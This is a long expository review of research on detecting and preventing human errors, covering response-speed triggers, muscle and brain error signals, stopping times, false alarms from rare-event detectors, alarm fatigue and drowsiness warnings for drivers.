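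Suppose that after 100 responses a person has a mean of 400 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 90. The fast line is at 310 and the slow line at 490. The next four responses take 380, 340, 300 and 275 milliseconds. The first three average 340, so nothing happens. The last three average 305, which is below the fast line, so the software triggers a test. The new responses also lower the fast line, but only by about 3 milliseconds, because the earlier 100 outweigh them.

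The rule adapts to each person and needs very little computing, but it will sometimes trigger when someone whose attention is fine happens to respond quickly three times in a row. If response times varied purely at random along a bell curve, the mean of three would still fall below the threshold for fast responses on about 4% of trials.

In the memory test, people had to recall the colours of six shapes they had just seen. They got an average of 2.10 right after a fast trigger and 2.26 after a slow one. The difference was statistically reliable but amounted to only about one extra colour in every six tests, even though the responses that set off the fast and slow triggers averaged 235 and 519 milliseconds, respectively. A test of how precisely people remembered a single colour found no reliable difference. Fast responding therefore seems to indicate a fairly specific weakness rather than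 a general loss of alertness.

Other triggers have used unusually fast or unusually slow responses. Shelat and colleagues describe a reading experiment by Franklin and colleagues, in which people pressed the space bar to see each new word. When readers' average time per word over the last ten words was much shorter than usual, they were more likely to report mind-wandering and later did worse on a comprehension test. Henríquez and colleagues had some success with the opposite signal in a SART, where sudden, extreme slowing predicted off-task thoughts. A designer would therefore have to find out whether speeding up or slowing down predicts mind-wandering in each new task.

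### Using prompts to prevent errors

A trigger that detects a bad moment could in principle deliver a warning instead of a memory test. Steinkrauss, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) tried this in three online experiments, reported in *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*. Pictures of cities and mountains faded into one another, and people had to press a key for cities but not for mountains, which made up 15% of the pictures. When three correct responses in a row averaged at least one standard deviation faster than usual, the word "Correct!" or "Incorrect" appeared under each of the next five pictures.

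In the first experiment, with 98 people, half received this triggered feedback and the rest saw the same messages at times fixed in advance. Triggered feedback slowed people's responses from 619 to 676 milliseconds, while feedback at fixed times did not reliably change their speed. Across both groups, people wrongly pressed for 26% of mountains just before the messages and 36% just after. Over the whole session, the triggered group made no fewer errors than the other group.

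Some of that slowing would have happened anyway, because people rarely keep up an unusually fast run. The second experiment therefore hid the feedback on every other trigger. People slowed by 65 milliseconds after visible feedback and by 29 after hidden feedback, so the messages themselves had an effect. A third experiment, with 353 people, confirmed this but found a smaller gap. Responses averaged 708 milliseconds after visible feedback and 695 after hidden feedback. Replacing the words with coloured circles did not change the slowing, nor did telling people what the feedback was for.

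In both of these experiments, errors rose after a trigger whether or not the person saw any feedback. This suggests that the trigger came at risky moments, and that the feedback neither caused the extra errors nor prevented them. The estimates are noisy because each set of eight trials before or after the feedback contained only about one mountain on average. Perhaps people slowed too little for a benefit to show. In deBettencourt's task, responses before an error were 54 to 74 milliseconds faster than those before a correct response, a difference several times larger than the slowing that feedback added in the third experiment. Speed may also be mainly a symptom, and if so, making someone press a little later does not restore their readiness to stop.

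Steinkrauss and colleagues also discuss earlier attempts to reduce errors with sound. Manly and colleagues played tones during a SART and told participants to use them as a cue to stay on task. Errors fell, but the tones worked equally well whether they played at random or were triggered by fast responses, so the benefit came from the reminder and predicting the error added nothing. Seli and colleagues gave similar instructions with their alerts, yet errors increased. In a visual search experiment, Wolfe and colleagues issued "speeding tickets", with irritating beeps and a message, to people who decided too quickly that a target was absent. The searchers slowed down considerably but became no more accurate.

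Annoyance may be part of the problem. In the second experiment by Steinkrauss and colleagues, people rated the feedback as more annoying than helpful. In pilot tests, alerts telling people to focus made some so angry that they quit. Workers who cannot quit might learn to ignore such an alert.

One closed-loop system did reduce lapses by changing the task itself. In an earlier brain-scanning experiment by deBettencourt and colleagues, people concentrated on either the face or the scene in a blended image. When their brain activity indicated that attention was slipping, the software made the part they were supposed to watch harder to see, then made it clearer as attention recovered. Lapses became less frequent over the training. This is promising, but making a display harder to read when an operator loses focus would be dangerous outside training.

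Simpler measures don't require predicting individual errors. Ralph and colleagues found that interrupting a dull clock-watching task with a rest or a different demanding task could reduce lapses. Esterman and colleagues found that errors increased less over the session when a single error could cost people a large sum of money. Neither measure suits every job, since a surgeon may be unable to stop and the stakes are already high for a pilot.

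All the methods that rely on speed need a steady stream of similar responses. Shelat and colleagues acknowledge that this limits them to monotonous tasks, and suggest that other ways of predicting lapses may suit driving better. If a train controller sets a signal every few minutes, the software has few responses to average, and a slow response may only mean that the decision was harder than the last one. The same rule may not work even when responses are frequent. Typists press several keys a second, but in Kalfaoğlu and Stafford's experiment they did not speed up before their errors, so a trigger tuned on the SART would have had no speed-up to detect.

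## Errors detected and stopped within the last half second

Response times record only completed actions, but muscle recordings also pick up actions that people begin and then abandon. These recordings show that many correct responses begin with the wrong action. Switching to the right one takes about a quarter of a second, and people usually don't know they did it.

### Wrong movements that stop in time

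Electromyography (EMG) records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In a typical experiment, people rest each thumb on a button and press one or the other according to the colour of a light. On most correct trials, only the muscle of the correct thumb contracts. On the rest, the muscle of the wrong thumb starts to contract but stops before it presses the button, and the correct thumb then responds. This false start is called a partial error. Rochet, Spieser and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting and correcting partial errors*, report that partial errors precede about 15–20% of correct responses in tasks like this. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, found them on 9–11% of correct trials when people had to respond to the colour of a word and ignore its meaning.

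In Rochet's experiment, the wrong muscle became active about 210 milliseconds after the light came on. The correct muscle followed about 130 milliseconds later, and the correct thumb pressed its button roughly 100 milliseconds after that.

Full errors also show signs of an attempt to stop. According to Vidal and colleagues, muscle activity at first rises as steeply for a wrong press as for a correct one, but weakens after about 30 milliseconds. A command takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, so the brain must have begun to hold the movement back within about 10 milliseconds of the muscle becoming active.

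The correction ratio measures how often such attempts succeed:

**correction ratio = partial errors / (partial errors + full errors)**

Vidal and colleagues apply this ratio to an experiment by van de Laar and others, in which young adults made partial errors on 10.1% of trials and full errors on 3.5%. The adults' ratio was 10.1 / (10.1 + 3.5), or about 0.74, so they stopped roughly three out of four wrong movements in time. Children aged 8 and 12 made almost three times as many full errors, yet their ratio was about the same, because they began far more wrong movements but stopped a similar share of them. Parkinson's patients on dopamine-replacing medication also made more errors, but because they stopped fewer of their wrong movements.

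Time pressure also makes wrong movements harder to stop. In *Distributional reaction time properties in the Eriksen task*, Burle, Spieser and colleagues (2013) asked people to identify the middle letter in a row of five, and told them to be accurate in one session and fast in another. Responses were about 90 milliseconds faster in the fast session, but the correction ratio fell from 93% to 71%. The same number of wrong movements would therefore produce about four times as many full errors (29% of wrong movements instead of 7%).

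People notice only a minority of these near misses, so an operator who reports none may still have had many. Rochet and colleagues explained partial errors to 18 students, showed them an example of the muscle recording, and asked them after every trial whether they had just made a partial error. The students reported about a third of their partial errors and falsely reported one on only 1.6% of the trials without one, so they were not guessing. They were more likely to notice a partial error if the wrong muscle had been more active or the correction had taken longer. Guzda and colleagues found the same two links in 47 people, though both were weaker when people also had to remember the position of a line.

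### The brain's own error signal

About 35 milliseconds after the wrong muscle becomes active, the EEG over the front and middle of the head begins to dip, a change called the error negativity. The thumb takes at least 70 milliseconds from the first muscle activity to press the button, so the dip starts before the press. It peaks shortly afterward. The dip is small for correct responses, usually larger for partial errors, and largest for full errors.

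The signal does not depend on seeing or feeling the error. Vidal and colleagues describe a patient who had lost the nerve fibres that carry information about touch and limb position, but who still produced a large error negativity when she pressed the wrong button. The most likely explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of each movement command and compares its expected result with the intended one, without waiting for feedback from the hand.

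This would also explain why the error negativity appears even when people are unaware of an error. The comparison takes a few hundredths of a second, while awareness seems to take longer. A later wave, the error positivity, generally accompanies only errors people notice. Rochet and colleagues suggest that people become aware of a wrong movement only once evidence of it builds up to a threshold, and that a quick correction interrupts the build-up. This fits their finding that people more often noticed the partial errors they were slower to correct. Whether awareness affects the size of the error negativity is less clear. Vidal and colleagues conclude that it does not for errors of action, while Pinet and Nozari cite evidence that it may.

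Pianists show a similar signal in a much more skilled task. *Error monitoring in musicians* (Maidhof, 2013) reviews experiments in which trained pianists played scales or classical pieces at speed without seeing their hands. Their EEG differed between wrong and correct notes before the note sounded. The difference appeared 150 to 80 milliseconds before the note when notes came about 360 milliseconds apart, and 70 to 20 milliseconds before it when they came about 125 milliseconds apart. Pianists also tended to play wrong notes late and more softly. When both hands played together and one hit a wrong key, both notes were late but only the wrong one was softer.

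The softer touch looks like a failed attempt to cancel the note, much like the weakened muscle activity in button-pressing errors. Hearing the note can't explain the EEG difference, the delay or the softer touch, because all three remained when the researchers turned the sound off. The delay complicates the EEG result, since even a correct note might produce a somewhat different signal if played late. Maidhof proposes checking this by comparing the errors with correct notes that pianists happened to play equally late.

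These lead times are short because a key press takes effect almost at once. The same kind of signal leaves more time to intervene when an action takes effect later. Maurer, Maurer and Müller (2015), in *Neural correlates of error prediction in a complex motor task*, had people use a lever to throw a virtual ball around a post at a target. On throws that missed, the EEG dipped about 250 milliseconds after release, more than half a second before the ball passed the target. The thrower could no longer change the ball's path by then, but software controlling the ball could have. However, the dip is an average over many throws, and a smaller one also appeared when the ball hit the target.

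These are all signs of slips. They would probably be absent when someone carries out a wrong plan, as the controller at Flaujac may have done.

### How late a person can stop

Researchers measure stopping with the stop-signal task. People press a key as soon as a cue appears, but on some trials a second signal tells them not to. Nobody can directly observe how long a successful stop took, because there is no key press to time. Researchers therefore adjust the delay between the cue and the stop signal until the person manages to stop about half the time. At that delay, stopping and responding take effect at about the same moment on average, so

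**stopping time ≈ usual response time − delay of the stop signal**

Healthy adults typically take 200 to 250 milliseconds to stop an action after a stop signal, according to Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020) in *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*. In one of their experiments, 32 people usually responded after 493 milliseconds, and the stop signal came after 280. The difference of 213 milliseconds estimates the stopping time, and it is close to the 204 that the team obtained with a more exact method. Larger movements can take a little longer to stop. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* reports 264 milliseconds for a movement towards a target.

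The muscles begin to relax earlier than these figures suggest. Jana and colleagues found small bursts of muscle activity in about half of the successful stops, and the bursts started to fade about 150 milliseconds after the stop signal. The remaining 60 milliseconds or so probably reflect a final stage of the movement that can't be stopped once the muscle has pulled hard enough to set the finger moving.

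These figures, placed on one timeline, show why a warning cannot prevent this kind of slip. The times are approximate and come from different experiments.

| Time after the wrong muscle becomes active | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 ms | Activity in the wrong muscle begins to weaken |
| 35 ms | The error negativity begins |
| 70 ms or more | The wrong thumb presses its button, unless the person has stopped it |
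| 130 ms | After a partial error, the correct muscle becomes active |
| 200–250 ms | Earliest time a person could stop in response to an outside signal |
| 230 ms | After a partial error, the correct thumb presses its button |

Even a perfect detector that sounded an alarm at the first trace of wrong muscle activity would usually be too late. People correct themselves sooner because they don't have to perceive an alarm first.

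An alarm based on brain activity before the muscles move could start earlier. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested how much earlier it would have to start, using the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that can begin more than a second before a person moves of their own accord. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describe the experiment as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people won a point if they pressed a floor button with their foot while a light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. At first the light turned red at random times, and people won about two-thirds of the rounds. They won only about a third after the computer learned to recognise the readiness potential and turned the light red when it predicted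 a press.

When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, people could cancel the movement without any visible sign of it. When it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, although they sometimes stopped before their foot reached the button. People can therefore sometimes stop a movement even after the "point of no return" for starting it. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment, in which Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that this point came about 130 milliseconds before the action.

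The readiness potential would be a poor basis for an error alarm because it precedes movements people want to make as well as those they would regret, and it does not distinguish between them.

### What a machine could do with the signals

Electronics could disable a button within a few milliseconds of detecting activity in the wrong muscle, but only if it were already known which muscle was wrong. In the laboratory, experimenters know this because they set the task. A machine programmed with the correct answer could ignore the wrong button without electrodes. Detection is also not yet fully automatic. Burle's and Rochet's teams marked the start of each muscle burst by eye because they considered this more accurate than software, and Guzda's team checked and corrected every mark their software made.

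The error negativity and related EEG signals are more promising here, because they reflect the person's own judgement that something has gone wrong. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews systems that use these signals to correct a machine. In one, people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the computer misread about 30% of their commands. When the cursor moved the wrong way, the person's EEG showed an error signal, which the computer detected with about 80% accuracy. When it detected one, it moved the cursor back, which reduced the error rate to below 9% in a test with two people.

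The system could be wrong fairly often and still be useful because errors in the task were frequent and easy to reverse. If the 80% accuracy applied equally to right and wrong moves, the computer would also have undone a fifth of the correct ones. That is tolerable for cursor control, but a pilot would soon switch off a system that cancelled one in five correct inputs.

A short delay might achieve much of the same benefit without sensors. In one experiment that Vidal and colleagues describe, people corrected their wrong presses after 179 milliseconds on average. A machine that waited half a second before acting on each command would give them time to make the correction. This would help less when people are tired. In an experiment by Boksem and colleagues, people had half a second to correct each error, and the share they corrected fell from 73% to 39% with mental fatigue. A delay would also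 be dangerous when the correct action is urgent, as in emergency braking.

For braking, researchers have tried to gain time instead. Blankertz and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment by Haufe and others, in which 18 people drove at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind a car that occasionally braked sharply. The researchers recorded EEG from the scalp and EMG from the right leg, and trained software to distinguish emergency braking from normal driving. They estimated that a simple real-time version would detect braking about 130 milliseconds earlier than the pedals alone, which shortens the stopping distance by just over 3.6 metres. EEG and EMG also improved early detection in a second study, in which 20 people drove a real car on a test track.

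That gain is useful, given that the ten drivers in *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* took 763 milliseconds on average to brake in an emergency. In *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, Nguyen and Chung (2019) report a much larger gain. Their software detected the intention to brake about 600 milliseconds before the driver braked, with 91% accuracy. If their drivers reacted about as quickly, the detection came less than 200 milliseconds after the emergency began. In that case, the software may have been responding largely to the driver's perception of the emergency rather than to a decision to brake.

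A system that uses electrodes to detect a driver's intention to brake can only speed up braking if the driver has already noticed the danger. A driver who is looking at a phone forms no such intention, so the system would miss the lapses that most need correcting. A car's sensors can detect that the vehicle ahead is slowing without anyone wearing electrodes.

A system that acts on a person's intention before they do also takes away their last chance to change their mind. A driver may prepare to brake and then see that swerving is safer. For this reason Blankertz and colleagues advise against using such signals to trigger critical actions. They mention another use, tightening the seat belts early, which would do little harm if the driver decided not to brake.

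Only an automatic aid could act on any of these signals in time. A wrong key press can be complete within a tenth of a second of the first activity in the muscle. A human supervisor watching the same EMG or EEG would need longer than that to notice an alarm and respond. In Jana's experiments, people waiting for a simple cue took between 405 and 493 milliseconds on average to press a key. Drivers taking over from an automated car need far longer.

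## Why accurate detectors of rare errors raise mostly false alarms

When errors are rare, a detector can classify nearly nine in ten moments correctly and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because it has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error. For the person who hears the alarm, the relevant measure is the detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that indicate a real error.

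### How the base rate affects an alarm

Suppose a detector monitors N moments and the base rate of errors is b. There are then b × N errors, and a detector with sensitivity s flags s × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N moments are error-free, and with a false alarm rate of f the detector wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms removes N:

**positive predictive value = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

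It is often easier to compare correct alarms directly with false ones:

**correct alarms / false alarms = (s / f) × (b / (1 − b))**

The ratio s / f depends on the detector, and b / (1 − b) depends on the task. If one moment in 1,000 contains an error, s / f has to be about 1,000 for half of the alarms to be right. The s / f ratio was only about two for the corrected MEG forecasts of missed targets.

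Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Engineers had already built sensitive collision alarms with low false alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the alarms would come before a real collision. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the same point about warning systems in general, including very sensitive ones with strict thresholds, in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*.

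### A detector tested in flight

*On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025) tested whether software could recognise errors from sensors worn in a real aircraft. Nine commercial pilots did tasks on a tablet in a laboratory, in level flight and in a spiral descent at twice the normal force of gravity. During the flights, the tablet was fixed to the cockpit window and another pilot flew. The participants tracked convoys from radio updates, classified targets on the ground, and had five seconds to acknowledge each warning. The tablet logged every error, and the researchers trained software to tell one-second sensor recordings of errors from error-free ones.

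With EEG, the software classified 87.83% of the recordings correctly in flight, almost as many as the 89.23% in the laboratory. This is impressive because movement and the aircraft's electronics can both disturb such weak signals. Eye tracking reached 82.50% in flight, though only four pilots supplied data. Heart signals were nearly useless at 51.50%, since guessing would give 50%.

The researchers chose one-second windows partly to capture the brain's response 50 to 500 milliseconds after an error, and they acknowledge that they classified errors after the fact, so the study does not show that EEG can forecast errors. A detector like this would help only when an error takes a while to cause harm, as when a pilot enters the wrong altitude. Differences in task difficulty may also have made errors easier to detect. The harder settings produced more errors, while the error-free recordings came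 from all settings, so software that detected only how busy the pilot was might have beaten chance.

The other limitation is the base rate of errors. Half of the recordings contained an error, which is sensible for training software, but working pilots make errors far less often.

### One error in 1,000 seconds

McGuire and Moshfeghi do not state a false alarm rate, but we can calculate one from their other figures. In flight, the EEG detector had a recall (sensitivity) of 84.4% and a precision (positive predictive value) of 87.7%. The data were balanced, so suppose there are 1,000 recordings with an error and 1,000 without. The detector would flag 844 of the recordings with an error. Those are 87.7% of its alarms, so it would raise 844 / 0.877 ≈ 962 alarms in total. The other 118 alarms would come from the 1,000 error-free recordings, which gives a false alarm rate of about 11.8%.

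Suppose that one second in every 1,000 contains an error. This rate is invented, and at 3.6 errors an hour it is high for a professional. The detector would raise about 3 correct alarms and 426 false ones an hour, or one alarm roughly every eight seconds, and about 0.7% of the alarms would be correct. The published averages are not exactly consistent, and the reported accuracy implies a lower false alarm rate of about 8.7%. Even then, only about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

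Accuracy does not reflect this problem. The detector would still classify about 88% of seconds correctly, while a broken detector that never sounded would classify 99.9% correctly. The next table shows how the working detector would perform at other base rates.

| Seconds that contain an error | Correct alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,519 | 213 | 88% |
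| 1 in 10 | 304 | 384 | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 422 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 426 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 426 | 0.07% |

For half the alarms to be right at one error per 1,000 seconds, the false alarm rate would have to fall 140-fold, to about 0.08%, with no loss of sensitivity. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for alpha waves, a threshold strict enough to make half the alarms right would catch only about 4% of the errors, so the pilot would get one correct alarm about every seven hours.

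### Getting more of the alarms right

One remedy is to use the detector only when errors are common, such as during a hard training exercise. If one second in ten contained an error, nearly half the alarms would be right. A slower warning sign, such as sleep loss, could help identify these periods. Software might ignore brief lapses of attention in a rested pilot but respond to them after a night without sleep.

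Another way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only when two signals agree. The in-flight figures for eye tracking imply a sensitivity of 79.9% and a false alarm rate of about 17%. If eye tracking's misclassifications were independent of the EEG's, requiring both to flag the same second would cut false alarms from 426 an hour to 74. Correct alarms would fall from 3.0 an hour to 2.4, and about 3% of all alarms would be right. Requiring agreement among four independent signals as good as EEG would raise that share to about 72%, but the detector would miss half the errors. Real signals are unlikely to be independent, because a jolt or a sudden noise can disturb the brain and the eyes together.

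Judging longer periods does more to raise the share of correct alarms. At one error per 1,000 seconds, about 45% of ten-minute periods contain at least one error. If a detector classified whole periods with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the EEG detector, about 85% of its alarms would be correct. We can't assume it would perform that well, and its alarms would be much less specific. Knowing that an error is likely in the next ten minutes might justify a break or a check by a second person, but it would not tell the pilot which switch to check.

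Software can also wait to see whether a sign persists before raising an alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting just over 30 seconds would have silenced all of these short alarms but delayed every other alarm by the same amount. That delay might be acceptable for gradual drowsiness but not for a baby who has stopped breathing. Waiting cannot help with the brain's response to an error, which is over within a second.

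### Forecasting who will struggle

In *Signals of Success and Struggle*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) forecast over a longer period. Thirty-five people who had never played the card game *Slay the Spire* fought easy battles for up to 25 minutes, then a much harder final battle. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a wristband recorded their pulse. The researchers trained software to predict from the easy battles who would lose the game. They tested it on each player in turn after training it on the other 34.

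Nineteen players won and 16 lost. The software's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of winners and the share of losers it classified correctly, was 0.70 with heart signals alone and 0.83 with eye signals alone. Using both raised it only modestly, to 0.86. The combined version identified 14 of the 16 losers and wrongly flagged 3 of the 19 winners, so 14 of its 17 alarms were right.

Those 17 alarms did well partly because losing was common. If only one player in 20 lost, about 23% of the alarms would be right at the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. Such alarms could still be useful to a teacher deciding which students to help, since the teacher would make only one decision per student and unnecessary help does little harm.

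The accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. Cao and colleagues narrowed 35 measures to 12, partly by comparing winners with losers, and they seem to have done this once for all the players. If so, each test player's result had already influenced the choice of measures. This would be a milder version of the leak that inflated the original MEG forecasts.

It is also doubtful that the software detected precursors. Its performance depended mostly on where people looked, and without that information the balanced accuracy of the eye signals fell to 0.40, worse than chance. Winners spent more time looking at their potions, consumable items shown at the edge of the screen, perhaps because they understood the game better. If so, the software identified players who needed more instruction, not competent players about to make a mistake. Cao and colleagues caution that the eye signals are specific to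 this game.

### New people and missing signals

Average accuracy also hides large differences between people. In McGuire and Moshfeghi's study, EEG accuracy ranged from 72% for one pilot to 92% for another. If both kinds of recording were misclassified at the same rate, and errors occurred once per 1,000 seconds, the pilot at 92% would get about 290 false alarms an hour and the pilot at 72% about 1,000. Seven of the nine pilots were above 85%, so the average describes most of them fairly well, but it overstates accuracy for the pilot at 72%.

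A detector may work on the people who supplied its training data but fail on someone new. Testing each person with software trained only on the others gives a better idea of how it would work without individual calibration. McGuire and Moshfeghi did this too, and EEG accuracy in flight fell by only one percentage point, to 86.80%. That is encouraging, but all nine participants were male commercial pilots recruited through one company, and the result doesn't show how the detector would work on a tired pilot at the end of a long flight.

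Some sensors supply no usable signal. Five of the nine pilots had no eye-tracking data because they needed prescription glasses to fly. An alarm that required EEG and eye tracking to agree would never have sounded for them. McGuire and Moshfeghi suggest that the physical demands of flying masked any useful information in the heart signals. This is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy was also only about 52% when they combined the laboratory and flight results.

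Sensor faults can also cause false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined alerts that warn controllers of aircraft coming too close to each other. Experts judged almost all of them false, 313 in total. One cause was that the system combined position data from misaligned sensors. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said the alerts made them less aware of the traffic situation.

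### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is right, and many stop responding when it is usually wrong. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on the effect with 256 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers that might be faulty, and participants decided whether to send each one for reworking while doing mental arithmetic.

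In every condition, the alarm went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the share of containers that were faulty. When about 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of alarms were correct, and when about 82% were faulty, 90% of alarms were correct. In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, they responded to almost every alarm when at least 70% of alarms were correct, but to only about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

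Ignoring these alarms was reasonable. The experiment penalised a missed fault and an unnecessary repair equally, so when fewer than half the alarms were right, ignoring all of them gave the best score. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic. In Getty's earlier experiment, people responded quickly to warnings that were usually right and slowly to those that were usually wrong, and their strategies were close to the best possible given the bonuses and penalties. The same behaviour becomes dangerous when missing a real problem is far worse than reacting to a false alarm. In such cases, if people cannot check whether an alarm is right, Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots usually have such orders for collision-avoidance warnings.

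Being able to check an alarm made a large difference. In the second experiment, participants could spend about eight seconds looking at the container's actual condition. They checked most alarms even when 90% were false, and hardly anyone ignored them, but they did the arithmetic more slowly. Making the check almost twice as long changed little, but giving participants a third task brought the cry-wolf effect back. They then ignored most alarms when 90% were false, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than nine in ten. Approving an AI agent's actions one by one could lead to a similar problem if nearly all the requests are harmless.

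An alarm based on a pilot's EEG would be hard to check. People can check a smoke alarm by looking for smoke, but an alarm for a probable error does not identify which action was wrong, and if it sounds before the error, there is no wrong action to find yet.

Evidence from real workplaces is less consistent. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward, called for action. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, ward nurses took an estimated 15.6 minutes to respond if the patient's monitor had produced at least 80 unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, compared with 7.7 minutes if it had produced fewer than 30. In intensive care,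 the estimates were 8.5 and 2.8 minutes.

That study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. Bonafide later led a larger study, which Children's Hospital of Philadelphia says covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of video. It found no association between the number of recent unnecessary alarms and response time. Nurses responded about 15% more slowly with each hour of their shift, and they seemed to use rules of thumb to judge which alarms might be life-threatening. The larger study is better evidence on the effect of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, but it does not rule out a gradual loss of trust over months or years.

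Air traffic controllers also seem to cope better than the students in the chemical plant. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded. They can watch the aircraft on radar, so they have the kind of independent information that helped Manzey's participants. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief, so the lack of response need not mean distrust.

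Frequent false alarms can still be worthwhile if the response is cheap enough. An alarm pays for itself on average when

**benefit of a correct alarm / cost of a false alarm > false alarms / correct alarms**

For the EEG detector at one error per 1,000 seconds, the right-hand side is about 140. If a correct alarm prevented a serious accident, a gentle prompt that took a second of the pilot's attention would easily meet this condition, while automatically cancelling the pilot's last input probably would not. But the calculation assumes that the pilot keeps responding. A pilot prompted every eight seconds would soon stop noticing the prompts, and would probably ignore the three each hour that were correct.

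## Drowsiness and distraction warnings for drivers

Almost every new car sold in the European Union must now warn its driver about drowsiness and about looking away from the road for too long. This is probably the widest use of precursors of human error. Fatigue plays a part in 10–25% of the EU's road crashes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the technical rules for drowsiness warnings. Trials in commercial fleets suggest that good warnings can roughly halve the number of drowsy episodes, but it is less certain that they prevent crashes.

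### What the sensors measure

Drowsiness monitors track either the driver's eyes or the driving itself. Eye-based monitors usually use a small camera with near-infrared light, which also works in the dark. Software finds the eyelids in each image and estimates the gap between them. PERCLOS is the percentage of images in which the eyes are more than 80% closed, which means a gap of less than 2 millimetres for someone whose lids are normally 10 millimetres apart. A driver whose eyes were this far closed for 9 seconds in a minute would score 15%. Ordinary blinks add little to the score. Fifteen blinks a minute, each covering the eye for a tenth of a second, would come to 2.5%.

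Blinks also last longer when people are drowsy, because their eyelids close and reopen more slowly. *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health*, a review of fatigue in commercial drivers, lists eyelid measures among the most promising ways to detect it.

The same camera can estimate where a driver is looking. The *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement the driver turns their head, while in a "lizard" movement they move mainly their eyes. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while glancing down at a phone.

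Other monitors use steering and lane position, which many cars already record. Alert drivers constantly make small steering corrections. Drowsy drivers make fewer, so the car drifts further and then needs a larger, faster correction. Software can count these corrections or calculate how much the car's position in the lane varies. This works without a camera pointed at the driver, but bends and crosswinds also affect steering, and the Commission considers the method difficult to use in towns. The method also detects drowsiness only after the person's driving has begun to get worse.

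### How far ahead the signs appear

To test whether a sensor detects drowsiness, researchers need an independent measure to compare it with. They compared PERCLOS mainly with the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, in which people press a button whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable times. Sleepy people respond late or not at all. The EU rules use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At level 7 they feel sleepy but need no effort to stay awake, and at level 8 they need some effort.

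The scale is quick to use but depends on sleepy people judging their own state. Test drivers give a rating about every five minutes, so the scale cannot show whether a sensor reacted one minute or four minutes before they became dangerously sleepy. Answering may also wake them slightly.

NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), a motoring club's research summary, describes an Australian study by Monash University that tested devices against actual driving on a closed track. One device, Guardian, uses a camera to detect eyelid closure. When it raised an alarm, the driver was six times more likely to leave the lane once within a five-minute period and 27 times more likely to have a near-crash. The alarm is therefore related to dangerous driving over a period of minutes, but these figures do not give an exact lead time. If near-crashes are rare enough, most alarms will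 not be followed by one.

A drowsiness system built into a Subaru did much worse, detecting only about 10% of the severe events. NRMA also gives it a "false alarm rate" of 33%, which probably means that a third of its alarms were false. If it meant that the system flagged a third of all safe periods, alarms would have been more common in safe periods than before severe events, which doesn't fit NRMA's report that a near-crash was 16 times more likely when the alarm sounded.

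The longest warning came from a test that drivers took before setting out, when they could still decide not to drive. Those who failed a three-minute tablet version of the vigilance task had around nine more lane deviations and up to 24 more near-crashes on the drive that followed.

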